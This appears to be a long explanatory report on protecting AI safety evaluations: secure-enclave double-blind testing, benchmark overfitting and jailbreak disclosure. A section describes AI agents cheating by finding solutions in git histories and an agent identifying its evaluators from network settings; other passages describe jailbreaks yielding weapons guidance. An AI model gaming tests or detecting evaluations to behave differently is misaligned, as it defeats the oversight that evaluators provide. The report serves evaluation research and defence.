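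Even an evaluator who has the model's weights can leak prompts through other tools. A grader that runs on another company's servers receives both the prompt and the answer. A commercial chatbot used to draft prompts, or a reference system used to match difficulty, also receives the prompts. To keep them secret, the evaluator must do all of this work on its own hardware or have people do it.

### How an enclave protects both sides

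A secure enclave offers two guarantees, which Trask and colleagues call privacy and veracity. Privacy means that the machine's owner cannot read what is inside the enclave. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who physically inspected the memory would find only encrypted data.

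Veracity means that outsiders can use a process called attestation to check which software is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that authenticate it. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes, and the chip signs the result with its key. Each party includes a random number in its request for this signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old one, and then compares the hashes in the report with the ones it expects. If the software is open source and always compiles to identical files, anyone can rebuild it and compute the expected hashes.

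The enclave protects a customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. The evaluator's code might copy the developer's weights, and the model's code might copy the evaluator's prompts. Each side could read the other's code before agreeing to run it, but that code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

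The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against the users, and that the hardware has no serious flaws. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues acknowledge in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that earlier secure hardware had several such flaws, including side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from signs such as timing. An evaluator might never learn of such an attack.

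### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a first trial, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's questions, so nothing in it was secret. The participants needed 28 minutes to agree on a computation and run it in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

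In August 2026 Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025 whose weights really were secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unused AILuminate prompts from MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. Both used PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on data that its owners don't share.

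Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One side starts an enclave with a cloud company and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
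4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can share a mock model or mock benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret files.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with the permitted parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

For AVERI's test, the enclave ran on Google Cloud with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarizes AVERI's own report by Carly Tryens, also says that only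 AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either test.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no violation rate, number of prompts or total cost, so it is evidence that the procedure works, not that the model is safe. All 30 authors are from organizations that took part, and half are from Google. They describe no attempt to break into the setup.

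The extra computing seems manageable. Trask and colleagues cite an earlier Nvidia figure of less than 5%. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, put it at 5 to 7% for ordinary use. When researchers also recorded the internal activity of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, the enclave slowed it by 33 to 38%. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the graphics processors. The recording tool requires far more of that traffic, which a benchmark that only collects answers avoids.

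Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. Model size is also an obstacle, because the pilot's model ran on one graphics processor and the largest proprietary models need many connected machines. In such clusters, the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the model.

### What the pilot left to trust

AVERI could not inspect all the code in the enclave. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's proprietary code would run without review or an approved list of functions. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare the hashes, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation reports.

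Google thus owned the model, hosted the enclave and vouched for it. In the general design, a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire to read the prompts, but in the pilot the cloud company was also the company being tested. Trask and colleagues concede that this arrangement increased the trust placed in Google. Having another company host the enclave, as Microsoft did in the 2024 trial, would separate the roles, but the model's owner would then have to load its weights onto a competitor's machines.

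An enclave also can't restore secrecy to prompts that a developer has already received, that leaked from a supplier, or that an evaluator once tried on a commercial chatbot. AILuminate's official prompts have passed through developers' interfaces, which is a good reason to draw on the reserve.

AILuminate grades the whole chatbot, including any filters around the model, but the technical report lists only weights and the software that runs them as the enclave's contents. If the enclave contained no separate filters, its results describe the model alone and probably make the product look less safe than it is. The developer could load its filters into the enclave too. Otherwise, the evaluator could estimate their effect by running practice prompts both in the enclave and through the public interface. If the public product gives violating answers to 2% of the prompts and the enclave's model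 to 5%, the filters prevent about three violations per hundred prompts. That estimate applies to listed harms, and the filters may prevent far fewer violations in a withheld category.

Running both versions would also help to check which model is being tested. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but does not show that the model's weights match those of the public product. Very different answers to the same practice prompts would be a reason to ask whether the weights differ.

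The test procedure can reveal a secret category. The developer reviews the evaluator's code in step six, and a grading rule or file name that mentions manipulative selling would reveal it. The evaluator should keep such text with the encrypted prompts. It should also withhold the model's answers from the developer, because a refusal often repeats what the user asked for. Scores leak a little information too, especially when a developer receives many of them. The pilot didn't have to hide its categories, since AVERI's prompts belonged to published ones.

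### Agents that find the test material

An AI agent, which uses tools such as a browser or command line over many steps, can come across test material without its developer's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published guidance on such cheating in late 2025 after finding examples in its own evaluations. One known loophole affected SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The task files included the software's git history, a record of changes to the code, where agents could find the solution.

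CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access, but in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. It advises evaluators to delete histories and other leftover files that reveal solutions, and to state the rules clearly. Its instructions for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had never prohibited looking up the answers online.

CAISI also uses several language models to search the records of each run for cheating. It began with models that flagged too much, had people check the results, and then refined the criteria. The models were more reliable when they were given the intended solution. This creates another way for a secret test to leak, because a model on a commercial server would receive both the prompts and the solutions.

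An agent can spoil the result of a safety test just by recognizing the test, even if it never finds an answer key. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out what it could about its surroundings, with all outside network access blocked except the route to its language model. The agent learned the institute's name from network settings and security certificates, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. If a folder had been named after a withheld category, the agent would have learned from it what the test was about.

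An agent with internet access can also leak secrets. If it searches the web for a phrase from its instructions, the search company receives that phrase. If it posts the phrase on a public site, developers may later collect it as training data. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests. The institute made these changes to stop agents from attacking real people, but the changes should also reduce leaks. An enclave with no outgoing connections would prevent this kind of leak, but it would exclude tasks that need live websites.

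### Marker strings

Some evaluators add a marker string, also called a canary, to every test file. It is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, made the practice well known. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Anyone can also give a model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. If the missing half has 16 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing it is

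$$\frac{1}{16^{16}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-20}$$

so a correct completion is practically proof that the model saw the string in training. It is weaker proof that the model saw the test, because people also quote marker strings in articles about contamination. The reverse error is more likely. Someone who copies three questions into a forum post, or translates them, will usually leave the string behind, and a developer's search will then miss the copy.

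The method also depends on developers running the search and acting on what they find. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data despite the marker, and left the benchmark out of its published results.

Marker strings suit practice sets and stored copies of hidden files, but not the prompts an evaluator sends to a model, since a block of random characters would reveal the test. A decoy prompt with an invented but ordinary-looking detail would be less conspicuous. For instance, the evaluator could describe a dispute with a fictitious shop and give the shop a different name for each developer. If a later model connected one of those names with the rest of the story, the evaluator would know whose copy had leaked. A model that doesn't recognize the shop may still have trained on the prompt, because models don't reliably memorize text that appears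 only once in their training data.

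## Limiting what repeated scores give away

A developer can overfit its system to prompts it has never read by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores best. An enclave can hide every prompt from the developer, but the developer still has to receive its scores, so neither encryption nor a no-logging contract prevents this adaptive overfitting.

### Picking the best of many versions

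Suppose a developer submits 27 versions of a chatbot, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and the evaluator scores each one on 1,000 hidden prompts. The scores vary by chance around 90%, with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. The best of 27 independent scores is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so if the developer publishes only that score, it overstates the pass rate by about 1.9 points.

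In practice the errors are not independent, because every version answers the same prompts. If the hidden set happens to be easy, all 27 scores rise together, and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. Only luck that differs between versions helps. With $\rho$ as the correlation between the versions' errors and $c_k$ as the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, the inflation is roughly

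$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives it in percentage points for a true pass rate of 90%.

| Versions tried | 1,000 prompts, independent errors | 1,000 prompts, correlation 0.9 | 12,000 prompts, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 27 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Real systems make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the 1.9 points to 1.2.

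Versions of a single model should be even more alike, but the correlation depends on how the evaluator computes the score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured five variants of one small language model on two tests. The correlation was 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but only 0.46 for the plain average of the two test scores. The average's correlation was lower because 91% of its random variation came from the smaller test, which had 1,319 questions compared with 14,042 in the larger one. A safety benchmark that gives a small hidden category the same weight as large ones would have the same problem.

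### Using one score to build the next version

Developers can also use the scores to decide what to build next, which inflates results much faster. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on machine-learning competitions in which the attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

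With 400 random submissions on 4,000 questions, the luckiest would score about 52.3%. The vote would score about 57%, although it would be right only half the time on new questions. For $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the inflation grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ when picking the best submission and with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when using the vote.

The attacker doesn't need to see the questions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports a similar attack on language-model benchmarks. The attack used random routers, programs that send each prompt to one of two models.

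In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used artificial data to show that an honest analyst can do much the same by accident. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined them into a classifier and scored it on the same hidden examples. The reported accuracy was over 63%, even though no classifier could truly beat 50% on random labels.

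### The reusable holdout

A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside for testing. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets people reuse one safely by revealing as little about it as possible. Applied to a safety benchmark with a practice set, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a threshold $T$, such as one percentage point, and a budget of $B$ disclosures.
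2. For each submission, it compares the practice score with the hidden score, adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two scores are close, the developer gets the practice score back and learns only that the hidden one is similar.
4. If they are far apart, the developer gets the hidden score plus random noise, and the budget falls by one.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

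A version that passes 95.0% of practice prompts and 94.6% of hidden ones would receive a score of 95.0%. One that passes 98% of practice prompts and 91% of hidden ones would receive a score of roughly 91%, which would use up one disclosure.

For $m$ submissions, an error of at most $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, Dwork and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

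hidden examples. The number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, so developers can ask many questions as long as few of them expose a gap.

The proof's constants are far too large for a real benchmark. They require about 55 million prompts for 100 submissions, ten disclosures, a five-point error and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof calls for, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting. But with a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy could be off by as much as four points. An honest developer who improves its system by two points might therefore see the wrong gain, and one who uses up the budget gets no more answers.

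Thresholdout is also poorly suited to withheld categories. The practice set has no counterpart to them, so the practice and held-out scores may differ widely even if nobody has overfitted, and every submission could use up a disclosure.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy needs no practice set. It posts a new score only if a submission beats the best posted score by a fixed step $\eta$. For a violation rate $v_t$, where lower is better, the posted rate is

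$$R_t = \begin{cases}[v_t]_\eta & \text{if } v_t < R_{t-1}-\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $[v_t]_\eta$ is the rate rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. The table follows five submissions with a step of one percentage point.

| Submission | Measured violation rate | Rate it must beat | Posted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | None | 6% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 5% | 5% |
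| 4 | 4.1% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 4% | 5% |

A developer who tries dozens of small random changes sees the same score each time and can't use it to choose among them. But the fourth version also gets no credit, though it may really be safer than the third.

The fifth row shows a worse problem for safety tests, because the posted rate stays at 5% even though that version gives more violating answers than the two before it. This is harmless in a competition, where only a team's best entry counts. But the public uses whichever version the developer releases, so a safety evaluator who uses the Ladder for feedback during development must still score each released version separately.

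With high probability, the posted score is within order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true score of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. Like Thresholdout's, the guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. With 12,000 prompts, 100 submissions and the best choice of step, the error bound is about 14 points at 95% probability.

The Ladder did much better than that in Blum and Hardt's experiments. Under the voting attack on 4,000 labels, its scores showed only a small bias, while the ordinary scoring used by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, became steadily less accurate. The version of the Ladder in that test automatically set its step to the standard error of the difference between a new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions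 from 200 teams. Only sixth and eighth place changed in the final top ten, so honest entrants lost very little.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that rates models by having users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It doesn't test safety, but it is the best-documented case of companies choosing among private versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found that the site let some companies test many models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate vision leaderboard. Google tested ten.

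To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different release candidates for a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulation is less convincing because they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize.

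The site's operator, Arena, replied that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In Arena's own simulation, the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the reply, adds that some variants really are better than others, and that finding the best one is part of what a benchmark is for.

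That last point is right, but it doesn't remove the bias from chance. The two identical copies each had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical variants would appear about 21 points too strong, which is between the two sides' estimates. Arena's users keep writing new prompts, so new votes then correct the rating. But with a fixed set of hidden safety prompts, a lucky score stands until the evaluator replaces the prompts.

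A model that is truly better on Arena may also be no better elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted an April 2025 statement in which Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference and should have made this clearer. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about Arena itself.

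Under its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. Companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private tests, for example to three at a time per company, but the policy does neither.

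### Why Kaggle entrants overfitted so little

On Kaggle, such overfitting has mostly been too small to matter. Kaggle randomly divides each hidden test set in two. Entrants see their scores on one part during the competition, and Kaggle ranks them on the other at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). In the most popular competitions, some with up to 35,000 submissions, the difference was usually under one percentage point. The largest differences came from competitions with tiny test sets, such as one with 90 public examples, or with splits that were not truly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting and question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable.

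*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges that researchers who run such competitions were surprised too. The similarity between models that Mania and colleagues describe is part of the explanation. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that people who act only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

This is good evidence that ordinary development does not resemble the voting attack, but it is less reassuring for safety tests. Kaggle's entrants knew that a second, unseen score would decide the prizes, so they had little reason to fit the first. A company that wants a good safety grade has a strong reason to fit the hidden set, because it will advertise that score. Small errors also matter more in safety tests. An error of one point hardly matters for a classifier that is right 75% of the time, but if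 AILuminate's reference system has a violation rate of 2%, one point separates "Good" from "Very Good".

### What category scores add

Kaggle entrants also received a single number for each submission. Safety evaluators often report more than one score. For example, MLCommons reports AILuminate results for each hazard category as well as overall.

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that all truly give violating answers to 2% of prompts, with independent errors. On all 12,000 prompts, the best version would appear to have a rate of about 1.75%. If the developer also sees scores for each of the twelve topics, they can route requests on each topic to the version that scored best on it. Each topic has only 1,000 prompts, so chance affects these scores more, and the combined system would appear to have a rate of about 1.2%.

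Allouah and Duchi prove that this is a general problem. When the number of criteria is fixed, the hidden set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a level roughly proportional to that logarithm, the hidden set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. This happens because the Ladder's protection relies on records being rare, and with many ways to weigh the criteria, many more submissions can set a record of some kind.

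They tested this with their random routers on four benchmarks. In one condition, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the router's score on every task, unless an earlier router had done at least as well on all of them.

| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and fresh data (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
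| Attacks that ranked first on reused data but not on fresh data | 49% | 95% |

The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, far more than any safety evaluator would accept. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

Reporting a separate score for a withheld category can also reveal the category. If the report names it, the developer can prepare for it before the next test. Even if the report leaves out the name, the developer could take AIR-Bench's list of 314 risks, make its chatbot refuse everything related to half of them, and see whether the score jumps. By halving the list each time, it would need only nine submissions to identify the category, if the category is on the list. Pooling several withheld categories into one score slows the search, but repeated tests would still reveal them.

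### AILuminate's online practice test

MLCommons says AILuminate's online practice test uses a random subset of about 50% of the full prompt set, which combines the practice and official prompts. This description could mean two things.

The test more likely uses the practice half, since MLCommons lists its prompts under the practice licence and calls only the official ones confidential. In that case, a version that scored well on the practice prompts by luck has no advantage on the official ones. But both tests use the same private grader, so its errors can affect both scores. Suppose two versions both truly give violating answers to 5% of prompts, but the grader catches 95% of one version's violations and only 85% of the other's, perhaps because the second's answers sound more cautious. Ignoring false alarms, the second version would score half a percentage point better on both tests. A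 developer who runs many practice tests can find such a version without knowing why it does well.

If MLCommons instead draws the practice prompts at random from all 24,000, about 6,000 of them would also be in the official test. About half of the inflation from picking the version that happened to score best in practice would then carry over to the official score, and a developer who recorded its practice traffic would have half of the secret test. MLCommons could rule this out by stating that the two sets never overlap.

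MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* keep practice results private, which stops developers from advertising unofficial scores but also hides how much a developer practiced before receiving a grade. Neither the guidelines nor MLCommons' description of the tests limits the number of official attempts or requires developers to publish every official result.

### Rules for submissions

The most effective rule is to base the published grade on a single run with prompts that no earlier version has faced. Even if the developer tried many versions and chose one that scored well by luck, that luck won't carry over to the new prompts. Each graded run uses up prompts, so evaluators need a reserve and a schedule for replenishing it.

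If the evaluator has to reuse prompts, a low limit on submissions helps much more than a generous one. In the first table, cutting versions from 100 to 27 removes only half a point of inflation, while cutting them from 27 to three removes more than a point. Three tests per release would be a reasonable limit. The limit should apply to a whole company, including its subsidiaries and contractors, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs proportionally more test examples as an entrant's number of accounts grows.

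Rounding works only if it is coarse. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which gave no protection against the voting attack. Blum and Hardt's analysis implies that the rounding unit has to be larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.9 percentage points for 12,000 prompts and 3.2 for 1,000. Grades are a form of rounding, but a system near a boundary can get a better grade by trying repeatedly. With a reference rate of 2%, a system whose true violation rate is 1.2% has about a 2% chance of earning "Very Good" in one official test, and about a 45% chance in at least one of 27 independent tests. An evaluator can therefore require a clear improvement before raising a grade, as the Ladder does, but should lower it as soon as a released version does worse.

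Delaying results limits how often a developer can learn from them. Blum and Hardt cite a method whose error bound grows with $\sqrt{r\log(k)/n}$, where $r$ is the number of times the developer sees results before choosing what to submit next. Returning 24 scores in two batches instead of one at a time would reduce the bound by a factor of about 3.5. For withheld categories, the evaluator should test only the version on sale and give no score before its release, but it should tell the developer at once about any failure that puts people in immediate danger.

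When the product is released, the evaluator should publish the date and overall score of every official attempt, and should not let developers withdraw any. Readers can then judge how much of a lead may be luck. Yang and Chen found that one leaderboard claim would lose its statistical support if the developer had tried as few as three variants, while another survived every correction they applied. Statisticians can also use the number of attempts to adjust the winning score, though *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that nearly tied models remain hard to rank even then.

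## Reporting failures and replacing used material

Suppose a hidden test shows that a chatbot pressures lonely users into spending money. If the evaluator tells the developer, the developer can fix the problem but also learns the category, so a better score on the next test would only show that the developer had prepared. Withholding the result keeps the category useful for testing unlisted harms, but the chatbot continues to exploit people.

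Reporting a failure leaves the evaluator's existing score valid as a measure of how the safeguards handled a harm nobody had announced. But the evaluator can no longer repeat the measurement on later versions and has to build a new category. An evaluator with several categories in reserve can therefore report failures more readily than one with a single category.

### How much to tell the developer

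In the fullest kind of report, the evaluator gives the developer the prompts the model failed and its answers, then retires the category. The developer can use this material to reproduce the failure and check its own fix. Under British government guidance, reports of weaknesses in safeguards should be easy to track and reproduce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

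The evaluator can also describe the failure without revealing the prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) recommends telling developers the general mechanism of a failure and the safety property it affects, while protecting the test material. This keeps the prompts secret, but the category is effectively public from then on. Unused prompts can still serve as withheld tests within that category. The evaluator can write a few new examples for the report so that developers can reproduce the failure without seeing real test items.

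Alternatively, the evaluator can withhold a failure from the developer for a fixed period, for example until it has tested the developer's next release. This differs from a traditional cybersecurity embargo, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe as a few months in which the company knows about a flaw and the public does not, so that the company has time to repair it. When the developer doesn't know about the failure, nobody is working on a repair, so withholding it can be justified only if the potential harm is minor.

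In 2026 Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker can weaponize the technique, and how easily others could discover it. SecurityBrief UK reports that, under the draft, a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

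Those criteria don't fit a chatbot that harms its own user, since no attacker gains anything. Maple and colleagues consider the severity, scale and reversibility of a harm, which apply more widely. An evaluator could combine the two approaches like this:

| Failure | Example | Report | Category afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could cost lives, or involves the sexual exploitation of children | Urging a user in a mental health crisis to stop essential medication | The same day, with the failed prompts | Retired |
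| Serious harm to individuals that is hard to undo | Pressuring users into large purchases | Within days, with a description and newly written examples | Added to the public list, with unused prompts kept hidden |
| Minor or reversible harm | Slipping unlabelled advertising into answers | After the next release, or after 90 days if that comes sooner | Kept secret until then |

The evaluator should publish such a scale before testing. Otherwise it could delay an awkward report and call the harm minor afterwards.

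Governments may act on a failure in less than 90 days. In June 2026 US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. An evaluator that had known about such a failure for months would have struggled to justify staying silent.

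### When a report leads nowhere

An evaluator may reveal a secret category to a developer without getting the failure fixed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, as of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor SpaceXAI all excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes.

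OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But participants have to sign agreements that forbid them to disclose their findings without permission, even after the companies fix the flaw. A public benchmark's maintainers can't accept those terms, because they might lose the right to publish their own results. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing.

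Before reporting failures, the evaluator should agree with each developer on a contact, a deadline for acknowledging reports and the evaluator's right to publish. It can later state publicly whether the developer fixed the problem. It should also notify all tested developers at the same time. Otherwise, only the developer that failed learns about the category and can prepare for the next round.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them consistently and notify all affected companies at once. They model it on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from better reporting channels, but the terms of the bounty programmes are public and support the complaint.

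### What evaluators disclose now

Current evaluators mostly publish scores and general descriptions, and share details privately. MLCommons' new jailbreak benchmark tests eight open-weight systems on plain harmful prompts and on the same prompts disguised with known techniques. Disguising the prompts raised the share of violating answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard in a technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

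| Evaluator | Publishes | Shares privately | Withholds from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons (jailbreak benchmark) | Each system's grade, plus results by harm and attack type pooled across systems | Full evidence with authorized auditors and researchers | Prompts, specific attacks, code and each system's results by harm |
| FAR.AI | Each model's failures by domain, and general types of technique | An unredacted report with developers, and with governments and established researchers on request | Operational details of successful attacks |
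| Gray Swan | Each model's scores, and results of its public competitions | Attack findings with developers, and competition data with CAISI | Test items |
| UK AI Security Institute | Trends across systems and some research on attack methods | Findings with developers and national security partners | Details of many individual failures |

MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for indiscriminate weapons, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and knowledge is the main thing attackers lack. For child sexual exploitation, experts advised that publishing each system's results would help organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish these results once it can attach reliable margins of error, which it could not do for this version.

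FAR.AI sent its full report to developers before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. Gray Swan's private service is less well documented. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers a continuous stream of attack findings for building safeguards. NIST confirms that CAISI receives competition data, including the strategies participants submitted.

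According to Computer Weekly, the UK institute has reported that every system it tested was vulnerable to some bypass, and that its testers went from needing minutes to find a universal jailbreak to needing several hours over successive models. When The New York Times watched the institute's team break a system's safeguards, it agreed not to name the system, according to its article in The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

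Developers disclose some outside findings in blog posts and in the system cards they publish with new models. These accounts typically name a class of weakness and mention a repair. The law firm Burges Salmon summarizes two such posts from 2025. Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found universal jailbreaks and ways to evade its filters by disguising text, and that it had changed the filters' design as a result. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of learning about them.

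These organizations have an easier choice than an evaluator with a withheld category, because their reports may use up a prompt or an attack technique but don't reveal an unannounced kind of harm.

### Whether a fix covers unreported variants

If developers could repair whole classes of failure after seeing a few examples, reporting would do more good, and retiring a category would lead to real protection against it. Some evidence suggests they can. In a 2024 experiment called *Rapid Response*, Alwin Peng and colleagues used a language model to generate many variants of each observed jailbreak and trained a filter on them. With one example of each strategy, the filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar ones by more than 15. Karne's fine-tuned guard is another example.

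Repairs to real products may block only specific wordings of a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely circulated wordings. In their experience, a jailbreak's underlying mechanism still works when it is built into a new prompt.

Timm and colleagues also tested two successive versions of xAI's model with the same attacks. An expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), the newer version had about as many as before or more. This pattern is consistent with a repair limited to biology, but they do not establish what xAI changed or whether it was responding to a report, so the comparison can't show how far the effects of reporting an example extend.

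An evaluator can measure this directly by dividing a category's prompts at random before the first test. It reports one half to the developer, keeps the other, and runs both again after the repair. It also reruns a second withheld category that it has not mentioned. The results might look like this:

| Violation rate | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reported half | 20% | 3% |
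| Unreported half | 20% | 11% |
| Unmentioned category | 18% | 17% |

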